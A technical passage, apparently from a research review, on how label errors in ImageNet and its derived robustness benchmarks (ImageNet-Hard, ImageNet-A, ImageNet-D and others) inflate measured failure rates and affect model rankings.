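Earlier projects reported much lower rates of images with several valid labels. In one of them, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked only for wrong labels and checked only images that an algorithm had flagged.

| Relabelling | Images checked or assumed correct | With several labels | Rate |
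|---|---|---|---|
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from which images people checked. Beyer and colleagues, who produced the ReaL labels, had six models propose classes for every image and kept the original label without human review when all six agreed with it. Raters therefore saw only 24,889 images, about 29% of which had several objects or synonymous labels. The ReaL labels omit any second object in the other 25,111 images.

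The 11.0% is the share of the 5,440 flagged images, not of ImageNet as a whole, in which most workers saw both the stored label and the algorithm's suggestion. These 597 images make up only 1.2% of the validation set. Workers could not report any third class.

The rate also depends on what counts as noticeable. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, including some a few dozen pixels wide that people could recognise only from the surroundings. They dropped this rule because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, but they attribute their high rate to having started with it. The current rule still covers anything a person notices within about five seconds.

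Projects also treat overlapping classes differently. ReaL can give one pair of sunglasses two labels, because ImageNet has both a "sunglass" and a "sunglasses" class. ReImageNet uses only one of two synonyms, but it automatically adds the broader class when one class contains another, so every image labeled "agaric" is also labeled "mushroom". Tsipras and colleagues told annotators to pick one label per object. These rules can change the share of labels counted as wrong or incomplete, even when annotators agree on what a photograph shows.

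### How far two relabellings agree

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL on 48,912 images, and they agree on whether the stored label is right for 86% of them:

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Most labels are correct according to both relabellings, so with these error rates the two would agree on 77% of the images by chance. Their agreement is about 0.39 on the κ scale that Geirhos and colleagues used, where 0 is chance.

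Under both relabellings, 6.1% of the labels are wrong, while 20.2% are wrong under at least one. The total number of wrong labels is therefore more reliable than the judgment on any single image. According to Guo, more labels are wrong under ReaL mainly because its raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of images, while ReImageNet's annotators could box any noticeable object. ReaL may also have missed errors in the images that no rater saw, since models trained on ImageNet can repeat its mistakes.

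Guo's error rate for ReImageNet is 11.1%, lower than the 12% that Volkov and colleagues report from the same annotations. Guo excluded the 2% of images that contain an object marked "not sure", which leaves 5,410 wrong labels out of 48,912. Excluding these images lowers the rate because unclear images are more likely than others to have a wrong label.

### The comparison with CIFAR-10

Guo also checked CIFAR-10's test labels against CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes per image. The most common vote differs from the test label for 0.8% of images, compared with ImageNet's 11.1%.

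Before any attack, 12% of the images in ImageNet's validation set are invalid, a larger share than the 7.3% that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 after an attack. The figures are not quite comparable, because the CIFAR-10 count includes only images that one model got wrong.

At least four differences between the datasets could explain the gap in label errors: the number of pixels, the number and narrowness of the classes, the number of objects in a scene, and how people assigned the labels. Guo notes that two datasets are not enough to separate the effect of narrow classes from that of the image source or the labelling rules.

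Northcutt and colleagues offer a better comparison because they applied one method to several datasets. They flagged images whose labels a classifier found unlikely and showed each to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the labelled object. The rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the other images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Wrong labels | Workers agreed on another label | Workers saw both labels |
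|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32 pixels | 10 | 0.54% | 0.18% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 by 32 pixels | 100 | 5.85% | 3.18% | 0.20% |
| Caltech-256 | Larger photographs | 256 | 1.54% | 0.74% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs | 1,000 | 5.83% | 2.86% | 1.19% |

Large images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high rate of wrong labels. CIFAR-100's images are as small as CIFAR-10's, but its error rate matches ImageNet's. Caltech-256 has larger photographs than CIFAR-100 and a much lower error rate.

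The tenfold rise in the label error rate from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 suggests that the classes matter more. The number of classes alone cannot explain the pattern, because Caltech-256 has more classes than CIFAR-100 but a lower error rate. Its classes may be easier to tell apart, or its makers may have checked the labels more carefully. Northcutt and colleagues found that datasets with more careful human curation generally had fewer errors.

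Narrow classes do not always have more detected errors. Kisel and colleagues left out most of the wildlife species that only experts can tell apart and still found that about 13.8% of labels were wrong in the remaining 625 classes. If those labels have changed little since, the other 375 classes have an error rate of about 9% in ReImageNet. But non-expert annotators would miss many confusions between similar species, so the true rate in those classes could be much higher.

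The share of images with multiple objects tracks image size more closely. Workers saw both labels in 1.19% of ImageNet's images and 0.39% of Caltech-256's, compared with 0.20% or less in the two sets of small images. A second object is easier to recognise in a larger photograph, although the photographer's choice of scene also matters.

None of the relabellings above varied the image size, so they cannot isolate the effect of resolution. To do that, researchers could shrink a sample of ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, show the original and shrunken versions to different people, and ask both groups to choose from the same classes under the same instructions. Any difference in error rates would then come from resolution. Repeating the test with broad classes such as "dog" would show how much the breadth of the classes matters. For robustness benchmarks, researchers would also need to attack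 both versions, because an image that people recognise when clean may still be easier to make unrecognisable at one size.

### What a second object does to an attacked test

Suppose a photograph shows a pier with a suspension bridge behind it, and the stored label is "pier". A model gives "pier" a probability of 50% and "suspension bridge" 45%. An attack can reverse the order by shifting only a few percentage points, and the benchmark counts this as a successful attack.

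The rule that the benchmark applies explains this. Let $f_k$ be the model's score for class *k* and *y* the stored label. An untargeted attack succeeds when

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta) \;>\; f_y(x+\delta)$$

If *Y* is the set of all classes that people see in the photograph, a fairer rule would require a class outside that set to win:

$$\max_{k\notin Y} f_k(x+\delta) \;>\; \max_{k\in Y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

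In the example, the attack would have to push some absent class, such as "container ship", above both "pier" and "suspension bridge". ReImageNet supplies *Y* for each validation image, but checking a model's existing answers against it would still overestimate robust accuracy. An attack that has already succeeded with "suspension bridge" can stop there, even though the same budget might have been enough to reach "container ship". A fair test would have to rerun the attack under the second rule.

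Tsipras and colleagues found that, even without any attack, models' accuracy was more than 10% lower on multi-object images than overall, but the gap nearly disappeared when any object in the picture counted as correct. In 650 of their 2,156 multi-object images, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the stored label. If a model's second choice is often another object in the picture, many attacks will change its prediction to that object. This is consistent with Ozbulak and colleagues' finding that most transferred attacks lead to one of the five most likely classes for the unaltered image, although those classes also include look-alikes that are not in the picture.

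Wrong labels can distort the score further. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph with the stored label "pier" in which annotators found a suspension bridge and a cliff, but no pier. If a model answers "pier" and an attack changes this to "suspension bridge", the benchmark records a loss of robustness even though the attack has corrected the model.

### Why 12% wrong labels do not limit accuracy to 88%

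Because 12% of the images have wrong labels, a model that always named an object in the picture could match the stored label on at most 88% of them. To reach 88%, it would also have to guess correctly which object ImageNet's creators had searched for when a picture showed several. If it picked one of the valid labels at random, its accuracy would be about 69%.

Yet EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers, matches 90.73% of the stored labels. Let *w* be the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on correctly labelled images, and *m* the share of wrong labels that it reproduces:

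$$\text{accuracy}=(1-w)\,a+w\,m$$

The limit of 88% assumes that *m* is zero, but Volkov and colleagues' results imply that *m* is at least 46% for EVA-02. The model matched the stored label on about 45,365 images in total. Of the 43,964 images whose stored label is right, it named a class that people saw in about 42,570, so it matched the stored label on at most that many. At least 2,795 of the matches must therefore be on images with wrong labels.

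Models can predict some of the wrong labels because many errors are systematic. ImageNet's creators labelled the training and validation images by the same procedure, so a model trains on the same mistakes thousands of times. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. If the errors were random, no model could predict which of 999 wrong classes an image had received.

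Models also learn which object in an image the label usually names. Beyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the valid labels would match the ImageNet label for only about 30% of the "desktop computer" images, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models matched it for 71.1%. Tsipras and colleagues describe photographs of soldiers in which people consider "military uniform" the main object, while models predict the ImageNet label, "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet.

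Some of EVA-02's 2,795 matches have other explanations. ReImageNet's annotators may have rejected a correct label, especially for an unfamiliar species. In other cases, the stored label may be the nearest available class. ImageNet has no class for compact cameras, for example, so "reflex camera" is a reasonable answer for one, though wrong. Annotators found no ImageNet class in 1,886 images. EVA-02 gave the stored label for about three quarters of these, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that was not built to reproduce ImageNet's labels, did so for about 40%. GPT-5.4's result suggests that the stored label is often a natural choice for such images.

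Wrong labels still lower EVA-02's measured accuracy. On about 1,400 images, it predicted an object that the annotators had found, but the benchmark counted the answer as wrong. Between 40% and 70% of all its errors are on images with wrong labels. These figures are for a standard model on unaltered photographs. A robust model under attack makes many more errors, so wrong labels should account for a smaller share of its errors.

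## Label errors in test sets built from model failures

Some robustness benchmarks consist entirely of images that models got wrong. Their makers want pictures that are hard to recognise, such as an object in an odd position or half hidden behind another, but this method also selects images with wrong labels. If a photograph of a weasel has the label "black-footed ferret", every model that recognises the weasel is marked wrong, and the photograph enters the benchmark as a hard case.

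Guo measured how often images selected because models fail on them have wrong labels. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have been fully relabelled twice, so anyone can apply a failure screen to them and count the wrong labels among the images it keeps. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the images and built 482 screens from 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet's own labels. Some screens keep an image if one model fails on it, and others only if many or all models fail. Some also test each model on several crops of the image and keep the image only if the model fails on every crop.

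### From 11% to 61% wrong labels

The share of wrong labels, as judged by ReImageNet, rises as more models have to fail:

| Rule for keeping an image | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| At least 40 of the 66 models fail | 7,303 | 38% |
| At least 50 of the 66 models fail | 5,735 | 42% |
| All 66 models fail | 1,892 | 61% |

Under the ReaL labels, the figure for the strictest screen is 69%.

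A simple identity explains the rise. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that the screen keeps, and *f* the share of all images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels among the kept images is then

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The product π*c* is the share of all images in the set that are both wrongly labelled and kept. Dividing it by *f* gives the share of kept images that are wrongly labelled.

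ReImageNet gives a definite verdict on 48,912 images, of which 5,410 have a wrong label, so π is 11.06%. The strictest screen keeps 1,833 of the 48,912, so *f* is 3.75%. About 1,118 of those have a wrong label, which is 20.7% of all the wrongly labelled images:

$$\theta=\frac{0.1106\times0.207}{0.0375}\approx0.61$$

The screen also keeps about 715 of the 43,502 correctly labelled images, or 1.6%. It is therefore about 13 times as likely to keep a wrongly labelled image as a correctly labelled one.

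The filter removes nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled images because at least one of the 66 models predicts the wrong label that ImageNet stores. This is expected if the models learned ImageNet's systematic mistakes from its training data. Wrongly labelled images still dominate the kept set because the filter removes almost all the correctly labelled ones.

A further 26% of the kept images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are the kind a hard test set is meant to collect, with a correct label and one object that none of the 66 models classifies correctly. For 71% of the kept images, at least one model predicts a class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture.

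Guo's study is a single-author preprint, and its code and data are not yet public. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. The main count is still easy to check, because the classifiers are public and other research groups produced both relabellings. ReImageNet's annotators saw class suggestions from a model, so they may have overlooked some correct labels that models rarely predict. That would make the 61% somewhat too high.

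### Stricter screens and better models

Each time a screen keeps half as many images, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of about 1.4. For screens that become stricter by adding models, Guo's fitted curve is

$$\theta\approx1.476\,\pi f^{-0.419}$$

Guo tested the approach by building screens from 36 models not used in the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

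Label errors account for a larger share of a better model's failures because better models make fewer real mistakes. Among the images that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets wrong, 18% have a wrong label, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models. A benchmark built from the failures of today's best models therefore starts with a larger share of faulty images than one built using older models.

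Researchers look for label errors in much the same way that a failure screen selects images, but they recheck the images instead of using them as a test. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on average across ten datasets, 51% of the labels their algorithm flagged were wrong. Guo ranked ImageNet's images by the probability that the 66 models gave to the stored label, from lowest to highest, and took as many from the top of the list as the strictest screen keeps. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77% of them.

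### Replaying a rule and auditing a released set

Guo examined published benchmarks using replays and audits. A replay applies a benchmark's selection rule to ImageNet's validation images, where the relabellings show which labels are wrong. An audit checks the images that the benchmark's makers released. The two can give very different results because the makers often used other images and removed bad ones by hand.

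| Benchmark | Replay of its rule on ImageNet | Audit of the released images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard | 53.6% wrong | 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label |
| ImageNet-A | 24.1% wrong | 10% wrong |
| ImageNet-D | 41.4% wrong | None by Guo |

### ImageNet-Hard

For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected images from ImageNet and six related test sets. They cropped each image at 36 scales and nine positions, and kept it only if CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, misclassified all 324 versions.

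This left 13,925 images. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 unusable ones, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author looked through the rest and flagged 3,133 as doubtful, and student reviewers rejected 2,280 of those. The team also dropped 370 images from near-identical classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They estimated that 14.7% of the labels in the final set of 10,980 images were still faulty.

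Guo traced 5,646 of these images back to ImageNet's validation set, and ReImageNet's annotations are conclusive for 5,464 of them. For 32% of those, none of the answers counted as correct in ImageNet-Hard matches anything the annotators found in the picture. ReaL's raters similarly rejected every suggested class for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of the full validation set.

Taesiri and colleagues do not describe how they arrived at 14.7%, so it is hard to explain why Guo's figure is twice as high. One likely reason is that the student reviewers saw only images whose labels one person had already doubted. A label that names a similar species or a related tool can look right to anyone who doesn't compare it with ImageNet's other classes.

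The evidence for the other half of ImageNet-Hard is weaker. One volunteer labelled 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer, and could decide on 143. Of those, 41% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 33% to 48%). The rate was 34% for 96 sketches and 66% for 32 photographs from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and against varied backgrounds. Some ObjectNet labels may correctly name an object that the volunteer couldn't recognise, but those photographs are still invalid because the label doesn't fit what a person sees.

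The volunteer also judged 30 images whose status was already known. Of the 14 wrong labels they reached a decision on, they missed 4. They never rejected a correct label, so the 41% estimate of wrong labels is probably too low. Guo's correction for the missed errors raises it to 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90%.

Guo also had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. In a sample of the ImageNet-Hard images that come from ImageNet, both models rejected 17% of the labels, but ReImageNet puts the share of wrong labels at 32%. In the other half of the benchmark, both rejected about 36% of the labels. This is close to the volunteer's figure but does not strongly confirm it, because the models miss many errors.

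### Why ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels

The volunteer also labelled 200 images from ImageNet-A. Of the 140 they could decide on, 10% had a wrong label (interval 5% to 16%). This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval also includes the 6.5% for the same 200 classes in ImageNet's validation set. The other 60 images were unclear. The share of wrong labels among all 200 images is 7% if none of the unclear images are counted as wrong and 37% if all of them are, so the audit does not rule out a higher error rate than ImageNet's. The two AI judges found only one of the 14 wrong labels, so they are nearly useless for this benchmark.

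To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded photographs from Flickr, a search engine and iNaturalist, where users identify wildlife. They screened the photographs strictly, keeping one only if two versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified all ten crops and gave the right class a probability of at most 15%.

The choice of classes explains part of the low rate. Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 ImageNet classes, avoiding those that overlap, such as "sink" and "medicine cabinet", and limited the models' predictions to those 200. Suppose a photograph labelled with one of these classes really shows an object from one of the other 800. A model that can choose from all 1,000 classes predicts the object's true class, and the screen keeps the image because the prediction doesn't match the label. If the model can choose from only the 200,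 it may predict the stored label, and the screen then removes the image.

Correctly labelled images benefit in the same way, because a model can no longer confuse them with look-alikes among the other 800 classes. In a replay on the 200 classes' validation images, Guo compared the two versions of the rule, using a single ResNet-50. The figures in the last two columns follow from the identity above:

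| Answers allowed | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled images kept | Correctly labelled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28.1% | 30% | 5.3% |
| 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 1.9% |

The restriction removes about two thirds of the kept images, but it removes correctly and incorrectly labeled images at similar rates. The screen therefore looks much stricter, but the share of wrong labels does not rise much. Guo's curve, which assumes that all 1,000 classes are available, predicted that 60.4% of the labels would be wrong.

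Even with the restriction, the replay gives 24%, compared with 10% in the released set. Hand selection probably explains much of this gap. In the one class whose selection they describe, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The ResNet-50 screen left 8,925, and limiting how often any one confusion could appear left 1,452. From these, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked 80 clear pictures, each showing a single object. They kept about one candidate in 18, while ImageNet-Hard kept nearly four in five. The photographs' source may also have helped, since iNaturalist's users probably identify a dragonfly more reliably than a search engine does.

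AdVQA, a benchmark of questions about images, supports the view that human checks can undo the effect of selecting for model failures. Its questions had all fooled a model, but people also confirmed that each one was answerable. Guo found that annotators disagreed widely about the answer to 10.5% of them, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set of questions about images.

### ImageNet-D and generated pictures

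ImageNet-D is harder to assess because its images never had a human label. To build it, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave an image generator prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and used the object in the prompt as the label. They kept the images that four models all got wrong. Guo applied this rule to ImageNet's validation images and kept 10.8% of them. Of those, 41.4% have a wrong label, almost exactly as the curve predicts.

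That figure applies to photographs with ImageNet's own label errors. In ImageNet-D, a label is wrong when the generator draws the wrong object. CLIP was one of the four models used to screen the generated pictures, and it gave the intended answer for roughly 94% to 96% of them, so no more than about 6% could pass the screen. If 1% of the generated pictures showed the wrong object and all four models failed on them, those pictures would make up at least a sixth of the kept images.

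Zhang and colleagues therefore had graduate students review the images, and 679 Mechanical Turk workers then checked them, with 91.09% agreement. This figure measures how consistently people judged the images and does not imply that 9% of the labels are wrong. The instructions also let workers accept an object that could merely be used as the labelled one. A bowl that could serve as a measuring cup might therefore pass, although ImageNet has separate classes for the two.

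### ImageNet-V2

ImageNet-V2 was not built from model failures, so it provides a second dataset for testing the effect. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), Anzaku, Hong and colleagues relabelled all 10,000 images and found that only about half clearly have a single label. Guo used their labels.

By these labels, 11.9% of ImageNet-V2's stored labels are wrong. All 66 models fail on 726 images, and 67% of those have a wrong label, compared with a predicted 46%. By the identity, all the models fail on about 41% of the wrongly labelled images. For ImageNet, using the ReaL labels, the figure is about 17%. The difference may arise because the models are less able to reproduce the mistakes in a newer collection than those in the dataset they learned from.

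The 67% could also be somewhat too high. The relabelling started from classes that models had proposed, so it may be biased against labels that no model predicts. Guo's corrected estimate, based on two AI judges, is 53% for the same 726 images.

### ImageNet-O and unwanted ImageNet objects

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures that are supposed to show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a good model should have low confidence in any answer. To make the test difficult, Hendrycks and colleagues kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class. The model may be confident because the picture really does show an object of that class.

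Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 randomly chosen ImageNet-O images and found an ImageNet object in 20.2% of them, leaving out unclear cases. Some of these errors came from overlapping categories, such as a cucumber in a picture originally labeled "pickle", and others from ImageNet objects in the background.

The screen for model failures may not be the main cause of ImageNet-O's label errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 20.2% of its images, compared with 27% to 53% in five other sets drawn from ImageNet's wider collection. ImageNet-O's rate is perhaps lower because its creators also selected the final images by hand. The original test used only 200 of those classes, so fewer than 20.2% of the images may be faulty for that test.

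A better model can score worse on invalid or ambiguous images. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" but passed because its confidence was low.

### Lower bounds for six derived sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six test sets without relabelling them. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, ReImageNet shows how often that shared answer is wrong. If the answer conflicts with the stored label more often in a derived set, they attribute the excess to wrong labels:

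$$\text{wrong labels}\ge(\varepsilon_{\text{set}}-\varepsilon_{\text{ImageNet}})\times n$$

Here *n* is the number of images on which the models agree, ε<sub>set</sub> is the share of those images on which their prediction differs from the stored label, and ε<sub>ImageNet</sub> is their error rate on ImageNet for the same classes. On ImageNet-A, the models agree on 3,541 images, and their prediction differs from the label on 14.80% of them, compared with 2.57% on ImageNet. Multiplying the difference by *n* gives 433 wrong labels.

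| Test set | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animal photographs) | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

These are lower bounds only if the two models make shared mistakes no more often on the derived sets than on ImageNet. That is doubtful because most of these sets are meant to be harder. If the models were both wrong on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they agree on, the estimate would fall from 433 to 170 images, or 2.3% of the set.

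The method also misses many errors because it ignores every image on which the models disagree. For ImageNet-V2, it finds an error rate of 4.4%, while the human relabelling found 11.9%. The table is better evidence that the derived sets contain wrong labels than of which set has the most.

### Images that every robust model fails under attack

As of October 2026, no one appears to have counted the wrong labels among the ImageNet images that all robust models misclassify under attack. The identity allows some inferences, but none has been tested.

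A model with a robust accuracy of 71% fails on 29% of the images. If it failed on every image whose label was wrong before the attack, those images would make up 0.111/0.29, or 38%, of its failures. If it failed on them at the same rate as on other images, they would make up 11%. The true share is probably closer to 38%, because a model is marked correct on a wrongly labelled image only if it reproduces ImageNet's mistake and still gives that answer after the attack. If it did so for one in five of these images, the share would be about 31%.

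The same calculation gives a much smaller share on CIFAR-10, where about 80 of the 10,000 test labels are wrong. These errors can explain at most 3% of the Livermore model's 2,629 failures, so most of the 727 invalid images in that study must be invalid for other reasons. Wrong original labels could therefore affect robust accuracy far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even if attacks at 4/255 rarely change what people see.

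Among images on which every robust model fails under attack, the share with wrong labels should be even larger, but probably below the 61% that Guo found without attacks. That figure was so high because all 66 models failed together on only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images. An attack searches for the most damaging change to each image for each model separately, so it should make every model fail on many more correctly labelled images. Likely examples are photographs of similar dog breeds or of several objects, where the attack only has to raise a close alternative above the correct class.

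A researcher could test this without new human labels by running AutoAttack on the public RobustBench models and looking up the shared failures in ReImageNet. This would count only labels that were wrong before the attack, not images that the attack made invalid.

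## Whether corrected labels change the ranking of models

Faulty labels can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Two models switch places only if the faults lower one model's score more than the other's, and by more than the gap between their scores. Several research groups have tested this by scoring the same models against both ImageNet's original labels and corrected ones.

### One ranking for the full set, another for the mislabelled images

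Northcutt and colleagues removed 1,488 images for which their workers could not settle on a single correct label. They corrected the labels of 1,428 others, for which most workers agreed on a class other than the stored one. When they re-scored 34 ImageNet models on the remaining 48,512 images, the ranking was essentially the same as before.

On the 1,428 corrected images alone, the order changed sharply. Several of the models that best matched the stored labels fell far down the ranking, and ResNet-18 rose from last place to first:

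| Model | Matches stored label | Rank | Matches corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

The two rankings of all 34 models are almost unrelated, although AlexNet and two other weak models were in the bottom four both times.

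The full ranking barely changed because a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average. Let *N* be the share of corrected images, $A_C$ the model's accuracy on them and $A_B$ its accuracy on all the others:

$$A=N\,A_C+(1-N)\,A_B$$

The corrected images make up 2.9% of the total (*N* = 1,428/48,512). ResNet-18 beats NASNet-large by 16 points on these images, but this adds only about half a point to its overall score. NASNet-large leads by far more than half a point on the other 97%.

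Northcutt and colleagues report that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the set. Their formula seems to give a much higher threshold. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the images with corrected labels, so the models would tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by just 0.9 points on the rest. In the standard PyTorch versions, ResNet-50 leads by about six points on ImageNet, so the tie would come at roughly 40%.

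Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse on the corrected images because they learn the dataset's systematic mistakes more closely. The way they selected the images may also have contributed. A single ResNet-50 proposed the alternative labels, and workers could only accept or reject them, which favours models that tend to agree with that network. The larger models could still recognise the objects. NASNet-large included the corrected class among its five most likely answers for 96.6% of these images.

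They report a similar pattern among 13 CIFAR-10 models, but only 18 images had corrected labels. A single image can change a model's score by almost six points, so the result adds little evidence.

### Comparisons within and between model families

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree by comparing every possible pair of models. If *K* pairs keep their order and *S* pairs swap, then

$$\tau=\frac{K-S}{K+S}$$

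Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A value of 0.90 means that one pair in 20 has swapped.

Models of the same kind tend to gain about equally from corrected labels. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested 12 versions of ResNet-50 that had learned their visual features without labels, each with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Under the ReaL labels, every model's accuracy rose by between 6.3 and 7.5 points. Three of the 66 pairs of models swapped order (a Kendall's tau of about 0.91), and no model moved more than two places. Changing the type of picture affected the ranking much more, with DINO falling from first on ordinary photographs to eighth on sketches.

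Larger differences appear between models that learned in different ways. Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the 48,114 validation images that contain at least one ImageNet class. They included supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's labels, image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures:

| Model | Type | Stored labels | ReImageNet labels | Gain in points | Change in rank |
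|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 2 to 2 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 3 to 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image-text | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 4 to 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 5 to 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 | 6 to 4 |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 7 to 6 |
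| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 8 to 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 9 to 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 10 to 10 |

Correcting the labels reverses the order of four of the 45 model pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.82 between the two rankings. In all four, an image-text model overtakes a supervised one. Some of the new gaps are small, such as the 0.2 points between SigLIP2 and EffNetV2, so the exact order in the middle of the ranking is uncertain. The language models stay at the bottom, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

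Under the corrected labels, a model gains credit for naming any object in the picture and loses credit for repeating a wrong original label. For EVA-02, these two effects almost cancel out. GPT-5.4 lost less credit because it reproduces fewer of ImageNet's mistakes.

ReImageNet also gives some independent evidence that a leading model can do worse than others on mislabelled images. On the 2,763 images that show a single class and have the wrong label, EVA-02 has the lowest accuracy of the ten models (35.6%) and GPT-5.4 the highest (46.1%). The annotators did not have to choose between a stored label and one network's proposal, but they saw suggestions from an image-text model, and these may have favoured similar models.

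The gain depends on how images that contain no ImageNet class are treated. Volkov and colleagues dropped them, whereas Kisel and colleagues, using the earlier labels for 625 classes, counted any answer to them as correct. These images make up 4.3% of that set. Kisel and colleagues' rule alone would add 2.6 points for a model that had matched the stored labels of 40% of them, and 1.1 points for one that had matched 75%. This may partly explain why they found gains of 6.0 to 10.8 points for multimodal language models. Even so, the top two of their 13 models kept their places, and none of the others moved more than two places.

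### ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers

Wrong labels are much more common in ImageNet-Hard, so corrections could have a larger effect there. Guo re-scored 103 models in two ways on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet's validation set.

Lenient scoring keeps the original answers and adds every class that ReImageNet's annotators found, so it can only raise a score. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the annotators found and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. Under strict scoring, the same model's score went from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes. These changes nearly cancelled out because it had almost twice as many successes as errors.

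The ranking changed little under either scoring method. Tau was 0.93 under strict scoring, where models in the top ten moved by up to two places, and 0.95 under lenient scoring. On a sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, with corrections from two AI judges, tau was 0.90. The 103 models form 5,253 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 still means that about 260 pairs swapped order.

Corrections had a clearer effect on effective robustness, which compares a model's score on a hard test with the score that its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts:

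$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{accuracy on the hard test}-\text{predicted accuracy}$$

Guo made the prediction by fitting a line through the scores of 67 supervised models, after converting each accuracy *p* to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to spread out values near 0% and 100%. A model with a positive result does better on the hard test than supervised models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

For 22 image-text models, average effective robustness depends on which answers count and which images are included:

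| Images | Original answers | Corrected answers | Source of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-Hard | −3.7 points | +2.1 points | Both |
| Half from ImageNet | −12.5 points | −8.4 points | Human annotators |
| Other sources | +6.5 points | +14.7 points | Two AI judges |

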